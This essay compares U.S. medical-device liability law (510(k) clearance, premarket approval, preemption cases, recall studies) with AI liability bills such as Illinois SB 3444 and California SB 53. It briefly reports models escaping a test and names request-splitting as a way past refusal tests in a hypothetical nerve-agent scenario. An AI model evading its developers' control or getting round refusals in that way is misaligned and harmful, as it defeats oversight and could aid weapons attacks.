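Congress could not remove existing devices from hospitals while the FDA reviewed them, so it let companies keep selling them. To stop these companies from monopolizing the market, Congress also let competitors sell devices that were "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, called the predicate. A company shows this equivalence in a 510(k) submission, named after a section of the statute, and if the FDA agrees, it "clears" the device.

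This exception became the usual route to market. The table uses figures from the Supreme Court's decisions in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) and *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). The review times are old, from a 1987 congressional hearing, but they differ by a factor of 60.

| | Premarket approval | 510(k) clearance |
|---|---|---|
| What the FDA asks | Is the device reasonably safe and effective? | Is it substantially equivalent to a device already on sale? |
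| Average review time | 1,200 hours | 20 hours |
| Devices authorized in 2005 | 32 | 3,148 |
| Can patients sue over the design? | Generally no | Yes |

### Why one patient could sue and another could not

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, a rule lawyers call preemption. Most injury suits rest on state law, so a federal statute can block them. The 1976 act forbids states to impose device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A state therefore cannot set up its own approval system for pacemakers without the FDA's consent. It was less clear whether a jury also imposes a "requirement" when it finds that a company designed a pacemaker carelessly.

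Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery in 1990 when her Medtronic pacemaker failed. Its lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart, had reached the market through a 510(k) submission, which asks the FDA to clear a device as equivalent to an older one. Medtronic argued that federal law preempted her suit, but the Supreme Court let it proceed. The 510(k) process is "focused on equivalence, not safety," so the FDA had never required the lead to have any particular design. If the older device was dangerous, an equivalent one could be dangerous too. In its clearance letter, the FDA had warned Medtronic that clearance did "not in any way denote official FDA approval of your device."

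In 1996, a Medtronic balloon catheter with premarket approval burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery. His doctor had used it in a heavily calcified artery and inflated it beyond its pressure limit, both contrary to the label. Medtronic might well have won at trial, but the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that premarket approval barred the Riegels' claims over the catheter's design and labeling. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that the FDA had reviewed this particular catheter for safety and required Medtronic to make it almost exactly as approved, and that a jury demanding a safer but less effective catheter would disrupt the FDA's decision.

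Scalia also argued that juries see the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped, while the FDA has to consider both. The FDA once approved a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of those who used it survived, because the alternatives were so poor. This is a good argument for protecting a company when the FDA knew of a risk and accepted it, but a much weaker one when the FDA missed the risk. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, quoted a former FDA chief counsel's warning that even the most thorough regulation may fail to identify a device's problems. She added that Congress had created no federal compensation for patients injured by approved devices, as it later did for people injured by vaccines.

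Despite this protection, a patient can still sue if the company violated an FDA requirement and state law imposes a matching duty. For example, a company that skips a sterilization step in its approved manufacturing process could be liable. But a company that follows the approved design keeps its protection even if a jury would have called the design grossly negligent. Ball's proposed shield for AI developers would not cover gross negligence.

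### When a company misleads the FDA

Premarket approval and clearance both rely on information from the manufacturer. The Supreme Court's *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) concerned bone screws that AcroMed wanted to sell for spinal surgery. The FDA turned the device down twice, the second time citing risks that other spinal devices did not have. With help from Buckman, a consulting company, AcroMed then split the device into its components, renamed them, and applied to sell them for use in arm and leg bones. The FDA cleared them in 1986.

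Doctors may lawfully use a device for a purpose not on its label, and surgeons put the screws in patients' spines. About 2,300 lawsuits followed. Many alleged that the companies had lied to the FDA about their purpose, and that the FDA would otherwise have kept the screws off the market.

The Court held that federal law preempted those fraud claims. It worried that companies facing such suits in 50 states might not seek clearance for useful devices, or might send the FDA large amounts of information it did not want. It also thought the FDA had enough power of its own to punish fraud. The agency can investigate, seize a device, and seek injunctions, civil penalties or criminal prosecution. A false statement to the federal government can bring up to five years in prison. Anyone who suspects fraud can also petition the FDA to act, as the Justice Department noted in a later brief.

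These penalties are severe, but they deter a company only if it expects the FDA to discover the lie and act on it. Injured patients have a stronger reason than the FDA to look for a lie, and a lawsuit lets their lawyers demand the company's internal documents. In the worked example about precautions, a shield failed when checks were too rare, and *Buckman* removed injured patients as a possible source of checks.

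Justice John Paul Stevens proposed a narrower rule. He agreed that these plaintiffs should lose. The FDA knew about the allegations and had left the screws on the market, so the plaintiffs could not show that the alleged fraud had made a difference. But he would have let victims sue once the FDA had found fraud and removed a product, and he objected that the majority's rule would leave them no remedy even then. His rule would have answered much of the majority's concern, since no jury would have to guess what the FDA would have done.

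*Buckman* matters less for a cleared device, because the patient can still sue over its design under *Lohr*. It matters more for a device with premarket approval. If a company hides a bad test result and wins that approval, *Riegel* bars an injured patient from suing over the design, because the FDA approved it, and *Buckman* bars a suit over the deception, because only the government may punish that. The company might face only a criminal charge, whereas Boeing faced both a criminal charge and the families' lawsuits after it misled the FAA.

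### What recalls reveal about the two routes

The case for giving approved devices more protection is stronger if the FDA's closer review catches most dangerous designs. Recalls offer a rough test of this. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011), the best-known study, examined the 113 recalls from 2005 through 2009 that the FDA thought could involve serious health problems or death. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71%) had reached the market through 510(k) clearance, 21 (19%) had premarket approval, and eight were exempt from review.

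Zuckerman and her co-authors concluded that the system needed reform. An FDA spokeswoman replied that the 80 recalls were a small number and "should be kept in perspective," according to the National Center for Health Research's *Report Blames Speedy FDA Clearance for Medical Device Recalls*. She had a point, because the study did not count the devices that companies never had to recall, and Maisel's *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data* counted 48,402 clearances between 1996 and 2009.

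The missing denominator could reverse the conclusion. Of the 101 recalled devices that had gone through one of the two routes, 79% were cleared, but cleared devices made up 99% of those the FDA authorized in 2005. If that year was typical and both kinds were equally likely to be recalled, about 99% of the recalled devices should have been cleared ones.

*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) calculated recall rates for 28,556 devices that reached the market from 2008 through 2017, accounting for how long each had been on sale. At any given time, approved devices were 2.7 times as likely as cleared ones to have a first recall, and 7.3 times as likely to have one of the most serious kind. Within nine years, 32% of approved devices had at least one recall, compared with about 13% of cleared devices.

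The FDA reserves premarket approval mainly for devices that can kill if they fail, and it watches them more closely afterward, so these figures don't mean that closer review makes devices more dangerous. Nobody has sent the same devices through both routes to compare the results. Recalls are also a poor measure of harm. As Dubin and colleagues point out, the manufacturer of Essure, a permanent contraceptive implant, withdrew it without a formal recall, and a metal hip implant that did great damage to public health never received the FDA's most serious recall classification.

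Still, *Riegel* protects a company from claims over dangers the FDA failed to find, so the number of those dangers matters. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes a study by Maryam Mooghali and colleagues of 193 high-risk devices that received premarket approval from 2014 through 2023. By July 2025, 35% had had a serious recall. The median recall came 2.6 years after approval, but the main clinical studies had typically followed patients for only six to nine months. The most common reason for recalls was a problem with the design or the choice of components or materials. Patients generally can't sue over an approved design, so the law protects companies most against a kind of failure that premarket review often misses.

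The prospect of legal protection does not seem to have drawn many companies to premarket approval, the harder route, either. From 2008 through 2017, the share of new devices with premarket approval rose from 0.7% to 1.5%. Companies have limited choice, because a device's risk class largely determines its route, but that protection gives them little incentive to seek closer review where the law doesn't require it.

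### The Sprint Fidelis suits

Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis lead connected the heart to an implanted defibrillator, which delivers a shock when the heartbeat becomes dangerously abnormal. Medtronic recalled the lead in October 2007, and patients across the country sued. The Supreme Court decided *Riegel* four months after the recall.

In January 2009, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed all 21 claims in the patients' combined complaint. That October, a Minnesota state judge dismissed more than 600 other suits, according to Informa Pharma Intelligence's *Judge Wields Pre-emption To Dismiss Medtronic Fidelis Claims*. The federal appeals court for the region upheld the federal judge's dismissal in October 2010. Mondaq (2010) called its decision the first published appellate opinion to analyze *Riegel* at length.

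The appeals court described a "narrow gap" for claims between *Riegel* and *Buckman*, in a passage that Bexis (2010), a blogger who defends device companies, quoted with approval. A patient must sue over conduct that violated federal device law, or *Riegel* bars the claim. The claim must also rest on a traditional state-law duty, such as reasonable care in manufacturing, or *Buckman* bars it. These patients' claims did not meet both conditions. Medtronic reached a comprehensive settlement, so the patients may still have received something, but they had to bargain without a realistic threat of trial.

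### How small changes add up

A 510(k) submission compares a device with an earlier device, called its predicate, which may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still earlier one. Suppose each new version of an implant fails 5% more often than the one before, a difference too small for laboratory tests to detect. After 15 new versions, the failure rate is 1.05¹⁵, or about 2.1, times the original. No submission would reveal this increase if each compared the new version only with the one before it.

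*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) traced the chain of earlier devices, or predicates, behind the clearance of the Da Vinci Si, a surgical robot. The chain included 50 devices of 15 types, including one that the FDA classified with operating tables and another with surgical gauze. A company can also compare different features of its product with different predicates, so every feature may have a precedent even though the combination is new.

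The metal hip implant mentioned above, DePuy's ASR XL, reached the market this way. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced it through 95 devices. The implant combined three features from different predicates, and DePuy did not have to test the combination in a clinical trial. It shed particles, and many patients needed another operation. Ardaugh and her co-authors concluded that the FDA had cleared a device that was "never shown to be safe and effective" (quoted by RAPS, a regulatory trade association). A registry in Australia showed the problem within nine months, so a trial might have caught it.

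Companies can use even some recalled devices as predicates, Redberg told UCSF (2013), the university where she works. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined cleared devices that had the most serious type of recall from 2017 through 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates the researchers could identify, 56 relied on a predicate with a recall of that type. Devices based on such predicates were 6.4 times as likely as comparable devices to have a serious recall of their own.

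A long chain is not always a bad sign. Devices with older predicates were less likely to be recalled, according to a companion study reported by MedTech Dive, perhaps because years of use had exposed the worst products. Chains also let companies make modest improvements without repeating every trial. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, nevertheless recommended phasing out the 510(k) process. It remains the main route, and nearly all AI-enabled medical devices use it, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Boeing used a similar shortcut when it certified the MAX by amending a 1967 certificate, and Illinois SB 3444, a bill on AI developers' liability, includes another, an exemption for "no material difference."

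The same problem is more serious for approved devices, because approval shields companies from lawsuits that patients can bring over cleared devices. A company that wants to modify an approved device files a supplement to its original application. The Supreme Court said in *Riegel* that the FDA evaluates supplements under largely the same criteria as a new application. But the FDA requires clinical data for only one type of supplement. That type made up 1.2% of the nearly 10,800 supplements counted in *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023). Most of the others concerned manufacturing, but more than 1,600 changed a device's design or components. A device's risk of recall was 28% higher for each additional supplement it received per year. The modifications may not have caused the recalls, since companies may modify heavily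 used or troublesome devices more often.

The Sprint Fidelis lead was one of these modified devices. The FDA had approved it through a supplement to the application for a mid-1990s device, and that type of supplement does not require clinical data. Premarket approval therefore barred patients from suing over the lead's design, although the lead had not gone through the full review that the Court described in *Riegel*. Courts could match a manufacturer's protection more closely to the FDA's scrutiny if they asked how thoroughly the agency had examined the particular change that caused the injury.

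## Illinois SB 3444: immunity in exchange for published safety documents

In February 2026 an Illinois senator introduced Senate Bill 3444, which would have let AI developers gain protection from lawsuits over mass deaths by publishing two documents on their websites. The bill didn't require any agency to review anything. By contrast, the maker of a heart catheter has to submit its studies to the FDA before premarket approval shields it from most lawsuits over the catheter's design. OpenAI supported the bill and later said that it did not support the shield. The bill stalled in May.

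### Which disasters the bill covered

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, applies to anyone who has trained a "frontier model," defined as one that took more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million worth of computing to train. Only the largest AI companies are likely to qualify, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

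The immunity covers "critical harm," which means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model must have caused or "materially enabled" the harm, either through someone's creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by doing something without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

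The shield is narrower than some headlines suggested. It applies if a model acting on its own shuts down a hospital network and 100 patients die. If a criminal directs the model through the same attack step by step, the shield does not apply, because a human has intervened and no listed weapon is involved. Ordinary negligence law then still governs the developer's liability. An Illinois statute would also generally affect only claims brought under Illinois law.

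But within that range, the bill protects developers only when the harm is very large. Suppose a model helps someone make a nerve agent that kills 99 people and seriously injures nobody else, and a court values each death at $5 million. A careless developer could owe $495 million. If a 100th person dies, the harm becomes "critical" and the developer owes nothing. Lawmakers sometimes limit liability for disasters because no company could pay for them, but usually with a cap or an insurance fund, which leaves victims with some compensation.

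### What a developer had to do

A developer loses immunity if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A merely careless developer would still be protected, and a grossly negligent one very likely would be too, since the bill does not mention gross negligence.

In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says that this sets the bar "very low." She says that liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on the company's state of mind.

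The developer must also have published a safety and security protocol, which describes how it manages the risk of critical harm, and a transparency report on the particular model. The protocol has to cover seven topics:

- how the developer tests for foreseeable critical harms
- what thresholds it uses to decide that a model poses a critical risk
- what it does to reduce the risk, and how it judges whether that works
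- whether and how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects its systems, including unreleased models, from theft or tampering
- how it will monitor a model it has deployed, and respond to harm
- how it decides that a new model needs further assessment

Serious answers to every item on this list would tell the public a good deal, but the bill requires only a "high-level summary" of each topic, and a developer can meet several of the requirements while disclosing very little. It can satisfy the requirement on outside assessors by writing that it does not use any. For the thresholds, it need only give an "illustrative summary" of actions it "may" take if a model reaches them, so it does not have to commit to delaying a release.

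The developer can also redact both documents to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. Some redaction is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model failed a bioweapons test might help someone build a weapon. But the bill has no provision for anyone to see the unredacted versions. It could have let a regulator receive them in confidence, as the FDA receives manufacturing secrets.

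To qualify for immunity, a developer must have adhered to its protocol "prior to the release" of the model. Immunity does not depend on adherence afterward, although one of the seven topics is monitoring after release, and outsiders can misuse a model only once they have access to it. A developer could promise to watch for users seeking help with weapons, release the model, and then reassign the monitoring team. It would lose immunity only if a court found that decision reckless.

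The bill waives both documents if the developer "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it has already evaluated. This resembles the FDA's 510(k) route but is better in one respect, because the earlier model must itself have been evaluated, which prevents a long chain of comparisons between unexamined models. A court could also ask whether the developer's expectation was reasonable. But the developer makes the comparison itself, before any outsider knows the model exists, and if it finds no material difference, it can release the model without a report and keep its immunity.

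The bill sets no minimum level of safety. A protocol that allowed a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe would qualify if it described how the developer measured that chance. The bill also names no one to read the documents, check them against the developer's conduct, or penalize a developer that publishes a misleading one. A judge would probably be the first person to compare the protocol with what the developer did, after at least 100 people had been killed or seriously hurt or $1 billion in property had been lost.

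### Promising instead of publishing

The bill also contains several deemed-compliance routes, which treat a developer as meeting its conditions if it has accepted or met another set of rules. Such clauses are common and often harmless. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all allow compliance through a designated, substantially equivalent standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In those laws, the clause saves a company from doing the same paperwork twice, but in SB 3444 it would also have given the company immunity.

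A developer that had "produced" a protocol substantially like the one in the bill could qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act. These requirements are in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and was published in July 2025. They are much more demanding than those of SB 3444. Signatories commit to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, report serious incidents, and give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each covered model.

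However, a company can meet the condition for immunity by agreeing to the code, even if it doesn't comply with it. A signatory fined by European regulators for breaking its commitments would still have "agreed to be bound" and could still claim immunity in Illinois. OpenAI signed the code in 2025, so it may already have met this condition when the bill was introduced.

Signing the code brings a smaller benefit in Europe. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of the most capable models may rely on the code to show that they meet their legal obligations until official technical standards exist. Developers that do not sign must show the European Commission that they comply by other adequate means. The Commission has also said it will focus its supervision of signatories on whether they follow the code, and may consider their commitments when setting fines. Since August 2026 it has been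 able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Signing the European code does not protect a company from claims by people its model injures. The code covers the company's dealings with a regulator, while other European rules cover compensation. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, makes manufacturers of defective software liable for certain kinds of harm even if they were not at fault. Illinois would therefore have given a company more protection for signing the European code than Europe does.

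A developer could instead sign an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement must give the agency access to the developer's frontier models for research, facilitate evaluations such as tests of cyber and biological risks, and let the government release information about evaluations of publicly released models. This is the best part of the bill, because people outside the company could test the model itself. But the model does not have to pass the tests, and the developer does not have to fix problems the testers find.

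OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with a federal AI institute in 2024, and Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft followed in 2026, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* If the wording of those agreements would have met the bill's terms, the bill's immunity would have rewarded the companies for something they were already doing.

A developer that took the federal route would have to file a certificate with the state attorney general attesting to the agreement. Lying in the certificate would violate the act, though the bill sets no penalty.

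Finally, a developer could satisfy the bill by complying with another state's substantially similar safety framework. This route would require actual compliance, not just a promise. But laws such as California's SB 53 require developers to publish safety documents without giving them immunity in return, so Illinois would have added a reward that the legislatures that passed those laws had not offered.

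As drafted, the bill also deems a developer that takes the European or federal route to have complied with the whole subsection that contains both the shield and the condition about intent and recklessness. A defendant could argue that signing the code therefore satisfies that condition. A court would probably reject the argument, since it would protect a company that had deliberately caused mass deaths, but victims' families would have to litigate it.

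### A test nobody ran

Suppose a developer publishes a protocol under which it asks each new model 200 questions about chemical weapons and releases the model if it refuses at least 95% of them. The protocol covers each of the other topics in a sentence or two. The developer's new model refuses 196 questions (98%), so the developer reports the result and releases the model.

Other developers also check whether a user can get the same information by splitting a request into harmless-looking parts. This developer never does because nobody there thinks of it, so nobody decides to ignore a known danger. Months later, a group uses the technique to make a nerve agent and kills 100 people.

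Under ordinary negligence law, the families must prove that a reasonably careful developer would have run the missing test, and that running it would have prevented the attack. The developer can argue that the killers alone are to blame, and a court would ask how foreseeable their conduct was. The protocol is evidence of care, but a jury may well think that 200 blunt questions were not enough. If the developer loses, it owes $500 million, at $5 million per death.

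Under SB 3444 the same developer owes nothing, because it published a protocol, followed it before the release, and reported the result accurately. It was careless, but carelessness is not enough to remove the immunity. A thin protocol even helps the developer, because a short list of promises is easier to keep.

Under a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, the families can still win by showing that competitors ran the missing test and that it was cheap. Their case is harder than under ordinary negligence, but the jury still decides whether the precautions were good enough.

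| | Ordinary negligence | SB 3444 | Rebuttable presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the thin protocol | Evidence of care, which a jury can reject | Helps secure the shield | Court starts by assuming reasonable care |
| Developer carelessly skipped the test | Pays if the families prove it | Pays nothing | Pays if the families overturn the presumption |
| Developer did almost no testing, but followed its protocol | Pays | Probably pays nothing | Very likely pays |
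| Developer knew of the danger and released the model anyway | Pays, perhaps with punitive damages | Can be made to pay | Pays, perhaps with punitive damages |

The last row matters less in practice than it might seem. To show that the developer knew of the danger, the families would need its internal messages, which they normally get only once a lawsuit is under way. If a judge required them to start by setting out specific facts suggesting recklessness, their case might end before they saw any of those messages. The bill does not specify whether the families must prove recklessness or the developer must disprove it.

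The rules also give the developer different reasons to run the test in the first place. Say the test costs $1 million, fixing the problem costs $20 million, and an unfixed model has a 5% chance of leading to this attack. Assume too that the families would win a negligence suit. The developer's expected liability is then

0.05 × $500 million = $25 million,

so it saves money by spending $21 million on the test and the fix. SB 3444 reduces that expected liability to zero, and the cheapest course is not to run the test. If the developer did run it, it would have to fix whatever it found or risk losing the shield, like the managers with the cracked solvent tank.

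The same problem discourages developers from reporting their results candidly. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told Illinois senators that at least three leading companies had disclosed that their models might meaningfully help novices build biological weapons (Cutinello, 2026, *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*). A family's lawyer could use such a disclosure to show that the company knew of the risk, and the company could answer that its safeguards prove it did not disregard the risk. Even so, a vague report would be safer for the company than a frank one, and the bill accepts both kinds.

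### OpenAI's support, and its retreat

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, filed the bill on February 4 and presented it at a subcommittee hearing on April 9. Cutinello described the bill as an initiative of OpenAI, and Transformer reports that Cunningham used the same phrase.

Caitlin Niedermeyer, of OpenAI's global affairs team, testified in favor of the bill. She warned against inconsistent state rules and said state laws could be effective if they reinforced "a path toward harmonization with federal systems," according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication that drew on reporting by Wired. A company spokesperson said OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

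Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told Munis that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." Anthropic backed a competing bill that would require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents without giving them immunity. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called SB 3444 a contender for the worst state AI bill ever. Wisor cited a poll by his own group in which 90% of Illinois respondents opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll question did not mention the conditions for immunity, so few respondents were likely to support an exemption.

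Cunningham backed away from the shield in mid-April, writing in an email to Politico that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, PPC Land reported.

OpenAI followed in May, when Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony obtained by Transformer that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the safe harbor for an endorsement.

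OpenAI may well have cared most about harmonization, which was the main subject of Niedermeyer's reported testimony in April. But that explanation for its support is hard to reconcile with the text of the bill. SB 3444 doesn't require any developer to publish a protocol or a report, and only makes publishing them a condition of immunity. Without the immunity, the bill would contain almost nothing for OpenAI to support.

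OpenAI's support for a much stronger bill, SB 315, also became public the same week as the testimony. SB 315 grew out of the bill Anthropic had supported. It requires outside audits and has since become law.

SB 3444 never reached a vote. The Illinois General Assembly's official record of the bill, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate set successive committee deadlines of March 27, April 24, May 15 and May 22. On May 22 it sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee, where it had started. Unless senators revive it, the bill will lapse when the legislature's term ends in January 2027.

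### The case for the shield

Supporters most often argued that differing state laws make compliance difficult. Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, an industry group, told the senators that smaller companies struggle to keep up with a patchwork of laws, and that Illinois could become a "compliance outlier" where some companies stop operating. Conflicting rules do waste money, some of which would otherwise go to safety work. But a company that has spent $100 million on computing for one model is not small. States can also agree on what companies must do without limiting what victims can recover. California and New York had regulated frontier developers without giving them such a shield, so SB 3444 would have increased the differences between state laws.

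A better argument is that the threat of ruinous liability may keep useful technology off the market. One lawsuit over a terrorist attack could bankrupt a developer whose model has helped millions of people, for a crime that somebody else committed. Tort law already limits this risk, since the families must show that the developer was careless and that its carelessness led to the deaths. Some risk remains because nobody has yet established what reasonable care requires of an AI developer.

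In the Price-Anderson Act, Congress limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, but it also required reactor operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurance pools paid about $71 million for claims and legal costs, according to PPC Land. Nuclear operators also need a federal license and undergo close inspection. SB 3444 would have given AI developers more complete protection than Price-Anderson gives nuclear operators, without requiring a fund, a license or inspections.

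Bullock suggested requiring AI companies to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to estimate the risks. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, doubts that the nuclear model can simply be copied. He told Politico that scientists know fairly well how to prevent a reactor accident, but that there is no comparable agreement about AI. If the government covered the worst losses without regulating AI risk, he said, it would be "giving up" on reducing that risk.

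OpenAI's chief global affairs officer has since argued for prevention more broadly. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wants federal testing to shift policy toward stopping harm before it occurs, "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward." That priority is reasonable, because compensation cannot undo 100 deaths, but it is a poor defense of SB 3444, which would have removed most of the accountability without requiring any testing. Lehane also now counts independent audits among the essential parts of a frontier safety law, and SB 3444 did not require them.

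When Cunningham filed the bill, California already required large developers to publish much the same information, without offering them immunity. This weakens another argument supporters could make, that companies need a reason to publish safety information and that publishing some is better than publishing none.

### Other ways to write the bargain

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the federal RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from civil suits over errors their AI products make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them to serve clients. The developer would have to publish a model card, which describes how it tested the model and where the model fails, and a model specification, which sets out how the model is meant to behave. It could withhold trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and it would have to update its documents within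 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new way the product fails.

These terms are better than SB 3444's. The documents have to be useful to doctors, who need to know when a diagnostic tool is unreliable, and the developer must keep updating them after release. The bill gives no immunity for recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. An injured patient could still sue the doctor. But the developer would keep its immunity for a carelessly designed product if it described the product's weaknesses honestly, even if the doctor had no practical way to guard against them. The bill has not become law and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

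Texas's AI statute, already in force, gives a company an affirmative defense if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and follows a framework such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Companies therefore have a reason to look for problems as well as follow a framework. The defense applies only to the state attorney general's penalties, which range from $10,000 to $200,000 for most violations. It would not block claims by the families of the 100 victims if they sued in Texas.

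The weakness of the Texas approach is that it relies on a framework NIST wrote as voluntary guidance, which organizations can adapt to their own needs. The framework sets no limit on acceptable risk, so two companies could substantially comply while accepting very different risks. That matters more when compliance brings immunity from liability for a catastrophe than when it brings relief from a fine of at most a few hundred thousand dollars.

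California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have made a developer's legal protection depend on certification by an outside organization. The state attorney general would have reviewed each private body's plan for keeping risks acceptably low before licensing it to certify AI models. A certified developer would have gained an advantage in court if someone sued it over an injury or property damage. Ball's proposal for private governance works in much the same way.

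In the nerve agent example, a competent certifier might have asked why the developer tested only blunt questions, and refused to certify the model until the developer did more. Or the certifier might have approved the 200 questions to keep a paying client, and the families would then face a developer whose legal protection had official certification behind it. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill back in May 2025, and it did not become law. A weaker form of the idea has survived in Connecticut, where the legislature passed a bill in 2026 to create a voluntary pilot program in which independent organizations assess AI systems, according to Transformer.

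## California's SB 53 and the dispute over OpenAI's compliance

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, offers AI developers no immunity for publishing safety documents, unlike the Illinois bill. Each of the largest developers writes and publishes its own safety framework and must then follow it. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules, and in September the group made a broader accusation. OpenAI denies both. California sued the company in November, but the suit concerns its models' escape from a test and relies on laws older and more general than SB 53.

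### A framework with legal force

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill than SB 53, in 2024. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, followed that bill with SB 53.

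Under the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the heaviest duties fall on developers that use more than 10^26 computational operations to train a model and had group revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

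- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

The framework has to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using its models inside the company. But the developer decides where to set the thresholds and which safeguards are good enough.

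SB 53 differs from the Illinois bill mainly in requiring developers to follow the protocols they publish. It would also allow the thin protocol in the nerve agent example, but a developer that published it and then skipped the 200 questions would break the law.

A developer can also change its framework at any time. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The wording seems to let a developer relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed rule, and explain the change afterward.

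### Reports, penalties and misleading statements

| What the developer must disclose | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | The public | By the time of release |
| Material change to the framework, with a justification | The public | Within 30 days |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of its models | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
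| Critical safety incident | The same office | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |

A large developer's transparency report must summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments the developer made under its framework, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer can include this in a system card, the report developers usually publish with a new model. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

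The law also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. If they reasonably believe that their company has violated the act, it may not punish them for telling the attorney general. A protected way to report problems outside the company is worth having, because several of Boeing's authorized representatives knew about a dangerous simulator result that never reached the FAA.

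A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim is not protected. The exception covers only statements, so a developer that fails to follow its framework has violated the law even if it sincerely believed it was complying.

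Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which depend on the violation's severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum is 0.2% of that, far below the European Union's maximum for AI developers. Late amendments cut California's cap from $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The same amendments added the good-faith exception and narrowed the list of incidents that developers must report.

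Suppose that a promised test costs $3 million and that skipping it counts as one violation. The developer saves at least $2 million by skipping it, even if the state is certain to find out. More frequent checks, which changed the outcome in the earlier worked example, would not help here, so the developer would need another reason to keep its promise, such as its reputation or the threat of lawsuits.

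### Compliance as evidence of care

No clause in SB 53 makes compliance a defense to a lawsuit, and one clause expressly preserves duties and remedies under other laws. People injured by a model therefore keep whatever claims they already had, though they cannot collect SB 53's penalties. The Legislature also declared that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, so it evidently did not regard publication as a substitute for care.

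Compliance could still help a developer in court as evidence of reasonable care, though it would not bind the jury. A jury should probably give compliance with SB 53 less weight than compliance with most safety laws. The owner of the building that burned without sprinklers had met a fire code that someone else wrote and public officials enforced. A developer that complies with SB 53 has kept promises it chose itself, which is good evidence of care only if those promises were demanding.

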